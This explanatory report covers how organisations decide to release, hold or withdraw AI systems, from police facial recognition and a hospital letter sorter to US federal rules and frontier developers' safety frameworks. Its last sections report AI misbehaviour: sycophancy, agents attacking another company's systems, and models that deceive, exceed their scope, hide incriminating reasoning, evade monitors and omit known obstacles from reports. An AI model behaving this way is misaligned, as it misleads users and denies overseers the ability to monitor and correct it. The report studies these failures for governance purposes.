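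The city had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, but it went ahead with the pilot anyway. Some critics think certain uses of AI are incompatible with human rights however well a model performs, and for them no fairness result could have justified Smart Check. An organisation has to address that objection at the first gate, before it builds anything, because measuring error rates cannot resolve it.

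### Facial recognition searches by UK police

British police can use facial recognition software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. A trained operator and an investigating officer examine the faces that the software returns. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The person affected by a false match is usually someone else in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect.

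The software scores how similar two faces are and returns only faces that score above a threshold set by police. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs split equally between six groups. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so every face returned was a false match. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one face, except for the last row, which comes from 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database.

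| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
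| *Right person found, all groups* | *99.8%* | *99.5%* | *99.0%* | *97.4%* | *91.9%* |

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at some settings false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for black women as for white women. The ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women amounts to about one false match in roughly 800 searches. The gap is not in doubt, though, because the 9.9% rate for black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 15%. That range is wide because the roughly 590 searches used only 60 black women, with about ten pictures each, and errors tend to recur across searches for the same person. The searches carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

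The disparity also affects who comes under suspicion. The laboratory estimated which groups would supply the top false match if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the top false matches. White men would be 29%, although they make up 69% of the arrests. The real figures will differ because the estimate assumes a database split equally between groups, and the real one is not.

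Raising the threshold nearly removes the disparity in false matches, but at 0.90 the software missed more people in some groups than in others, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones. At 0.85, both disparities were small in this test. The laboratory said the differences in false matches at that setting were not statistically significant, and its criteria count a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant. With so few people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the system treats the groups equally.

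The volunteers' photographs were also generally clear, but police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives each search more chances of a false match. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many errors occur in police work, though they are good evidence that the errors fall unevenly.

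### The threshold goes up and comes down

The policing minister told Parliament in a written answer that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias in October (Jones (2026), in *Police*). According to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered that the threshold be raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

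The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches each month gave officers a possible match to investigate. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change significantly reduced the bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". DESIblitz reported that the police lead for the database said the decision to reverse the change "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This is a serious argument, since a missed match can leave a violent offender free.

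But a lead can point to the wrong person, and the 56% and 14% figures count right and wrong matches together. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match and only 8% of the correct ones. If police pictures behaved similarly, many of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. If police pictures are much worse, the stricter threshold may have removed many correct identifications as well. The police could have found out by running both settings on old cases in which they had later confirmed the suspect's identity.

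The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, according to the Home Office's summary, a search at the police's setting has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. In the laboratory's test, searches reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where about 10% or more of searches for black women returned a false match.

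### What the Home Office has done since

The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, more than a year after the threshold was lowered. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate and announced it had bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Cognitec said later versions of its software had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police were using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9.

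The case for the lower threshold depends heavily on the officers who check the matches. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells such software, the inspectorate found in November 2026 that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces did not always record their searches. Without complete records, the lack of reported errors is weak evidence that there were none.

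The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the threshold went up, so police are probably not using the stricter setting, unless the count includes searches on other systems.

The replacement algorithm did much better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Tested on the same volunteers at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, it found everyone who was in the database and returned no false matches. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the test still included only 60 black women. Counting each of them once, the upper 95% bound on the share of black women for whom the algorithm would return the wrong person is about 5%.

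The result also depends on the threshold setting. At 2010, false matches rose to 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7727, the algorithm found 95% of black men and 90% of black women. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test treats later changes to the national settings as "a matter of operational policy" for the police. Unless a rule fixes the permitted range, police could again choose a setting that produces a disparity.

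The Home Office calls the new algorithm "without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, and expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027. A year earlier, it had expected the algorithm to be in use in 2026. The department also plans a legal duty to test police technology for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system if the force breaks the rules.

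### Fixing the gap and the power to stop

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure carefully and explained its choice, but Lighthouse Reports' account includes no figure for the largest gap the city would accept. The closest thing to a limit was that the model should be fairer than the staff, and the city could no longer check this once the pilot began. Without a figure, officials could have called a 22% gap tolerable if the model had saved money, or condemned a 5% gap if the project had become a political embarrassment.

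The police had an earlier warning that could have prompted them to set a limit. In 2023 the laboratory tested a different algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and found a significant imbalance between groups at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Suppose police chiefs had then set two conditions for the national system: a false match rate of at most 1% for every group, and at least a 95% chance of finding a person who is in the database. On the laboratory's figures, the old software fails at every threshold in the table. At 0.85 its false match rate for black women is too high, and at 0.90 it finds too few people.

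The police might still have decided that the software was too valuable to switch off. But they would have had to break a published limit openly and explain why, instead of changing a setting the public did not know about. They would also have had to measure usefulness by correct identifications, because the second condition requires it. Weighing a disparity against unsolved crimes is legitimate, but forces that had just lost three quarters of their leads were badly placed to decide how much bias was acceptable.

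In both cases, the people who ran the system also decided whether it continued. Amsterdam's officials ended their own project, and the NPCC both raised and lowered the threshold. An operator can use that power well, as Essex Police did when it paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks itself, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But nobody could have forced Essex to pause by pointing to a limit it had agreed to beforehand.

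The people affected by the errors had much less influence. Amsterdam's welfare recipients at least knew about Smart Check and could object before the pilot. People whose faces are in the police database could not object to a threshold change that even the data protection regulator did not know about. The planned watchdog could take some of that power away from the police, but it will need a numerical limit to enforce. If the new rules require only a test for bias, a force could comply by running the test, even if it found a large gap.

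## Acting on the verdict: holds, waivers and retests

Amsterdam and the British police had test results but no agreed rule for acting on them. The hospital should register such a rule along with its criterion, because after a sorter fails, its builders will find reasons to give it another chance.

| Result | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on every criterion | Release | Only the configuration that the testers examined |
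| Pass for some registered groups, inconclusive for others | Restricted release | Staff keep sorting the other groups' letters |
| Inconclusive | More testing | The hospital fixes the number of extra letters before anyone reads them |
| Fail | Repair and retest | New test letters |
| Fail with no attempts left, or with a fault that nobody can repair | Abandonment | Staff go on sorting by hand |

A restricted release is easy to abuse, because leaving out the worst group improves almost any result. Suppose the sorter makes 15 errors on 1,000 urgent letters, which is inconclusive, and 6 of them are on the 100 letters to the heart clinic. Without those letters, it has 9 errors in 900 and an upper bound of about 1.7%, so somebody will propose releasing it for every other clinic. With a dozen clinics, though, one will often have a high error rate by chance. The restriction is sound only if the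 hospital registered the heart clinic as a separate group beforehand, or tests the restricted sorter on new letters.

The hospital could also start with one of the eight sites. This doesn't change the error rate, so it is a poor substitute for passing the test. It is a good precaution after a pass, though, because fewer patients are exposed before monitoring finds any fault the test missed.

When a system already in use fails a later gate, holding it means switching it off. NIST advises organisations to plan for a backup, look for the root cause, and set criteria for putting a repaired component back into use. The hospital's backup is a group of clerks who can still sort 1,000 letters a month, so the hospital can't move all of the clerks to other jobs once the sorter is running.

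It is hard to abandon a system after spending money on it, but some organisations do. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Setting a limit on the number of attempts before the first one makes the decision easier, because nobody then has to prove that the next version is hopeless.

### Manual review or a hold

Under the gate in *AgentAssay*, an agent goes live if its tests pass and cover a set minimum of its tools, decision paths and other behaviour. If the tests fail, the gate blocks it. An inconclusive result, or a pass on tests that covered too little, goes to a person. *AgentAssay* allows this because a team may prefer accepting an uncertain result under human oversight to blocking every deployment. The hospital's rule is stricter because an inconclusive result keeps the sorter out of use until tests on more letters are conclusive.

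The lenient rule makes sense for software agents. Runs cost money, so *AgentAssay* recommends a cap of 30 per scenario in routine testing. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs. By the exact method, it passes a 30-run test only if it fails at most once, and an agent with a true success rate of 93% would pass only 37% of the time. Blocking every inconclusive result would therefore stop most good updates. A team can also undo a bad update quickly if someone is monitoring it.

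The same rule would be dangerous for the letter sorter. A sorter with a true miss rate of 2.5% has a 0.3% chance of passing the test on 1,000 urgent letters, but about a 76% chance of an inconclusive result. If reviewers approved half of all inconclusive results, they would release such a sorter about 38% of the time. The chance of release for a sorter with a true miss rate of 1% would rise much less, from 79% to about 90%. Reviewers who read the missed letters may do better than chance, since they can see how ill the patients were, but they have no more evidence about the miss rate than the testers had.

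Manual review is defensible when errors do little harm, show up quickly and can be undone. A hold is the better rule when errors do lasting harm or stay hidden for months, as long as the present arrangement is tolerable. Under either rule, the person who reviews the result should not be the one waiting to release. *AgentAssay* reports an inconclusive result with an exit code that build systems treat as a failure, but teams can downgrade the failure to a warning. If a team does this without naming a reviewer, the gate releases inconclusive versions automatically.

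### Who decides

NIST advises keeping go/no-go decisions independent of vested financial or reputational interests, which rules out others besides the vendor. A project manager who promised the board a launch in March has a reputational interest, and so does a senior doctor who has praised the sorter at conferences.

The hospital can divide the work. The project team configures the sorter and never sees the test letters. The testers keep the letters, run the registered program and report to the medical director, who has no part in the project. The panel of patients and doctors then applies the registered rule and decides on restrictions, waivers and objections that the test doesn't cover. It should not reconsider the 2% limit.

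Independence can also make people too cautious. Someone with no stake in the sorter loses nothing by holding it back, and can easily imagine being blamed for a false release. So the panel should include someone responsible for the 300 urgent patients a year staff now miss.

### What a waiver contains

Sometimes a hospital has good reason to release a system that has not met a criterion. Suppose the sorter makes 14 errors on 1,000 urgent letters, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 2.2% and the result is inconclusive. Then a flu outbreak leaves the hospitals short of clerks, and letters go unopened for three weeks. Patients may be safer if the hospitals use the sorter than if the letters keep waiting.

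A waiver for this case needs a reason, a signatory, an expiry date and compensating measures. The reason must explain why meeting the criterion would do more harm than breaking it. The signatory should be a named person who does not run the project. On the expiry date, the sorter is switched off unless someone signs again. Until then, the compensating measures reduce the extra risk, for example by having a nurse reread the routine pile. If the nurse catches half of the sorter's misses, a true miss rate of 2.2% falls to 1.1%.

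The waiver leaves the limit at 2%. If the hospital raised the limit to 2.5% instead, every later version would face an easier test, and nobody would have to justify the exception. The hospital should also count its waivers. If it has waived the same criterion three times in a row, either the criterion is wrong or the managers have stopped taking the gate seriously.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

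American federal agencies use AI under a system of tests and waivers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, set out the current version in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a March 2024 memorandum with many of the same requirements. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

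Before using such AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the product and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results. The second option gives the test cases to the company that wants to sell the product. OMB separately encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on the test data.

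The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who was not involved in development reviews it, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. That official answers for failures but usually also wants the project to go ahead.

A waiver under M-25-21 has most of the parts that the hospital's has:

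| Part | Rule in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Reason | A written finding, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that meeting the requirement would put people's rights or safety at greater risk overall, or would impede the agency's critical work to an unacceptable degree |
| Signatory | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
| Expiry | None, but the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time |
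| Compensating measures | Not required |
| Disclosure | A report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary |

The first permitted reason describes a false hold, and the flu outbreak would qualify. The second is much looser, because nearly any delay impedes something. The chief AI officer's duties also include promoting the use of AI, so the only person who can grant a waiver has a professional interest in granting one.

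The larger weakness is that an agency needs a waiver to skip the test, but not to use a system that does badly on it. In that case, an official only has to accept the risk. OMB requires a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing at "an appropriate level", but it doesn't define that level or tell agencies to set one before the test. M-25-21 is therefore mainly a gate on procedure, and a hospital that copied it would still have to add a performance threshold.

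OMB exempts pilots from its requirements if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Agencies must still apply the requirements where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. Amsterdam's pilot lasted three months, but its errors could still lead to real investigations.

### How agencies have complied

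Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI, and the rule had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reviewing breast exams and colonoscopies, and moved four others out of deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued everything that fell short.

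Other agencies had poorer results. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated inventory. Even a completed inventory field shows only that an agency says it did a test, not how well the system performed.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the department classed it as not high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

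Agencies can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, so the small number of waivers doesn't show that they are meeting every requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system this way, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft assistants. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant's output is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But unlike a waiver, reclassification lifts all the requirements at once and needs neither yearly renewal nor the chief AI officer's signature.

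Later reports suggest that classification is the weak point. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general found that it needed better classifications for such uses, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the Internal Revenue Service, which has hundreds of AI uses, had not yet assessed the risks of some.

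In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). That reading is generous if a recruiter looks only at the applicants the AI ranks highest, because everyone else is then rejected on the AI's ranking alone. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

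### Retesting

A team whose system has failed usually wants to try again. If each test has a 5% risk of a false release, the risk of at least one false release in five independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The danger is greatest for systems near the limit. A sorter with a true miss rate of exactly 2% has a 3.8% chance of passing the test on 1,000 urgent letters, and about an 18% chance of passing at least once in five tries. At a true miss rate of 2.5%, the chance over five tries is only about 1.5%.

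Reusing the test letters is worse. Suppose the developers study the 15 letters the sorter got wrong and add rules that correct 10 of them. On the same 1,000 letters, the sorter now makes 5 errors, and the upper bound is about 1%. On new letters it may still miss 1.5%, because the rules may fit only those 10. Developers often need to see the errors to make a repair, and doing so uses up the test set. One hospital receives only enough urgent letters for about one full test a year.

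The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts and split the 5% risk between them. With two attempts at 2.5% each, the sorter passes an attempt if it makes at most 11 errors on 1,000 urgent letters. A sorter with a true error rate of 1% would pass at least one of the two attempts 91% of the time. If the first result is inconclusive and nobody has changed the sorter, the testers can add 1,000 new letters to the old ones, as in the sequential tests planned in advance, and the sorter passes if it makes at most 27 errors on all 2,000. If the developers have changed the sorter, the old results are for a different system, and the testers must start the count again.

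It is not always obvious which changes call for a retest. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The aim is sensible, but the rule is hard to apply because an agency may not know that an evaluation has become misleading until it repeats it. The hospital's rule, which counts any change to the registered configuration, is easier to follow, but it requires a retest even for small improvements.

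### Changes approved in advance

To make such improvements easier, the FDA lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can put a listed change into use without a new application, provided the change meets its acceptance criteria. If the change doesn't meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not put the change into use.

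The letter sorter's vendor could have a similar plan for retraining the sorter every year on recent letters. The plan would set the number of new test letters and the maximum number of errors. If the new version failed, a hold would cause little disruption, because the hospital would keep using the old version, which has already passed.

Such a plan still has to limit the number of tries. If a manufacturer retrained its device every month, every version was exactly at the limit, and each test had a 5% risk of a false release, the chance of at least one pass within a year would be 46%. The FDA also doesn't review each result before the change goes out, so the plan depends heavily on how carefully the manufacturer tests its own product.

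### The GPT-4o update and the case for a veto

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process did not test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

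The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was good, because people tend to like being flattered. It may even have been a sign of the fault. Testing the update on more users would have made the result more precise but no more relevant.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user tests looked good. It also added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback.

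The episode is a strong argument for letting experienced testers stop a release, but it is one case, seen in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 are bad, and that testers object to 4 of those and to 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 objections would be right. Holding releases on such objections could still be worthwhile for a chatbot, because users keep the previous version while the developer investigates. For the eight hospitals, however, a two-week delay to a sorter with a true miss rate of 1% means about eight more missed patients.

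A veto is also open to abuse, since nobody can check a feeling. Three rules would limit this:

- An objection can hold back a system that has passed, but a good impression can never release one that has failed.
- The objector writes down what they saw. A doctor might suspect that the sorter underrates letters in which the family doctor apologises for bothering the hospital.
- The hold lasts two weeks, during which the testers try to turn the objection into a measurement. If they can't, the panel decides whether to continue the hold and records why.

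Many objections will turn out to be measurable, as sycophancy was once OpenAI decided to test for it. For the rest, the *Measure* chapter of NIST's playbook advises organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The hospital should document such a risk even when the panel overrules the objection, so that anyone investigating a later failure can see that someone had expected it.

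### A decision record for the letter sorter

The panel's record should be short enough for its members to read before they sign. In this example, the hospital registered two attempts, so all the confidence bounds are at 97.5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Letter sorter, version 3.2, in the configuration registered on 2 March. First attempt of two. |
| Urgent letters marked routine | 10 of 1,000, upper bound 1.8%, limit 2%. Pass. |
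| Routine letters marked urgent | 70 of 1,000, upper bound 8.8%, limit 10%. Pass. |
| Registered groups | Care-home residents: 2 of 100 urgent letters missed, upper bound 7.0%. Inconclusive. Other patients: 8 of 900, upper bound 1.7%. Pass. |
| Silent trial | 1 of 63 urgent letters missed. A network failure ended the trial after 19 of 30 days, so this criterion is not met. |
| Objection | One doctor suspected that the sorter underrates apologetic letters. The testers found 2 misses in 200 urgent ones, too few letters to settle the question. The doctor withdrew the objection, and the next test will report these letters separately. |
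| Decision | Restricted release. Staff keep sorting handwritten letters and all letters about children and care-home residents. |
| Waiver | Covers the 11 missing days of the silent trial. *Reason:* a new trial would take a month, in which staff would miss about 25 urgent letters and the sorter, at its measured rate, about 8. *Compensating measure:* a nurse rereads every letter marked routine for the first 30 days. *Expiry:* 30 April, when the sorter goes off unless the panel has approved the results of those 30 days. *Signed:* the medical director. |
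| Next test | After any change to the configuration, and within 12 months in any case. For care-home residents, once the doctors have found another 900 urgent letters. |
| Signed | The chair of the panel, who has no role in the project. |

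## How frontier AI developers hold back models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, also held models back in 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August and cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November. A letter sorter harms patients by making mistakes, but a frontier model can also do harm by being good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers therefore use thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the hospital didn't need.

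### Two kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A release standard sets how well those safeguards must work, or how well the model must behave, before release. Similarly, building rules often require sprinklers in tall buildings, and an inspector will reject a tall building if its sprinklers don't work, but not because of its height.

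A model can reach a capability threshold and still meet the standard for release. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" is the highest capability level and describes what a model can do without safeguards. The framework allows release at that level if the safeguards are good enough. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model.

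A developer has to show that a model meets a release standard, so an inconclusive result means holding the model back. With a capability threshold, the developer should instead have to show that the model is below it, so an inconclusive result means adding the safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. This caution makes sense because tests tend to underestimate a model's abilities. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, a more skilled user may still succeed.

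### What the developers' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. For release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

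Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally paired each capability threshold with safeguards, and the company promised not to pass a threshold without them. Version 3, from February 2026, loosened this promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on regular risk reports, in which it describes its models' capabilities and safeguards and judges the remaining risk.

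The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for similar areas and for harmful manipulation. The company's testers look for early signs that a model is nearing a level, so that the company can prepare. Once a model reaches one, the team must write a safety case, and a company body must find it adequate before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this review also covers large-scale internal use.

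All three companies describe the capabilities that trigger safeguards in more detail than the standard the safeguards must meet, partly because the standard is harder to write. A developer can list tasks that a dangerous model could do, but how well a safeguard works depends on how hard people try to get around it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to a gate. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to write and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. The criteria include measurable "risk tiers", which developers define by the model's capabilities and, where suitable, by its tendencies or by risk estimates. They must include at least one tier that the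 model has not reached.

The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act, for example by withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or by adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

The criteria must also include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or people get around the safeguards. This margin covers more than a confidence bound, which allows only for chance in the choice of test cases. Suppose a developer will accept 1% of harmful requests getting through, and its test gives an upper bound of 0.6%. The model passes if the developer thinks new attacks could raise the rate by half after release, to 0.9%, but fails if it thinks they could double the rate to 1.2%.

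The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size. A developer could comply on paper with a very small one, and the EU's AI Office would then have to argue that it was inappropriate.

### The mean or the upper bound of added risk

For some dangers, the most useful measure is added risk, meaning how much more people can do with a model than with the tools they already have. Raman and colleagues let developers compare the mean or the upper confidence bound of added risk with a limit, and the choice matters a lot when studies are small.

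Suppose testers give 120 volunteers a harmless laboratory problem that stands in for a dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Six of the 60 people without the model solve the problem, and nine of the 60 with it, so the model adds an estimated 5 percentage points to the success rate. If the limit is 10 points, the model passes when testers compare this estimate with the limit, but not when they use the one-sided upper 95% confidence bound, which is about 15 points. With the same success rates, the study would need about 240 people in each group to bring the bound below 10.

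The table gives the chance that a model passes in a study with 60 people per group, if 10% of people succeed without it.

| What the model really adds | Passes on the mean | Passes on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 59% |
| 15 points | 20% | 1% |

If the developer uses the mean, it will release one in five models that break the limit by a wide margin. If it uses the bound, it will hold back about four in ten models that add nothing. It can reduce these false holds by running a larger study, whereas a developer that uses the mean has little reason to pay for one. The bound is the better choice for harms as serious as a weapon attack, and the proposal is too permissive in letting the developer choose.

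Both rules also need a fixed baseline, because small increases can add up over several releases, as they can with updates to the letter sorter.

### GPT-6 Astra: delay and release

OpenAI's first hold of 2026 came after its AI agents accidentally compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks to improve how it isolated and monitored its training systems. In August it concluded that Astra, a model not involved in the incident, might reach the Critical level, and slowed the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

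In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but information about those flaws could have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and experts tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

The evidence on safeguards largely compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also modelled tests on the Hugging Face incident, giving each model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

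These are large improvements, but they don't show that Astra was good enough, because OpenAI gave no minimum. The result of 91.5%, up from 59%, would meet a minimum of 90% but not one of 95%. The result of zero is also hard to interpret without a sample size. If there were 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

A release criterion for resistance to attacks has to specify how many tries the attacker gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, covers attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside material such as web pages. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the old rate. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI sets a number of attempts, and a model passes only if it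 withstands all of them.

Astra did worse than Sol on one safety property, monitorability. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could control this text better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning that it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in the first place. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but a registered limit for monitorability could have stopped the release under the bank's rule, where a good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad one on another.

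### GPT-6.1 cancelled, GPT-6.2 released

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

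OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling a planned launch because of how the model behaved. It did not cancel the whole 6.1 generation, since it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

OpenAI did not quantify its threshold when it confirmed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the academic Andrea Baronchelli agreed with the decision but noted that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Another academic, Fazl Barez, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

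OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The model is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the first that OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety document. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring.

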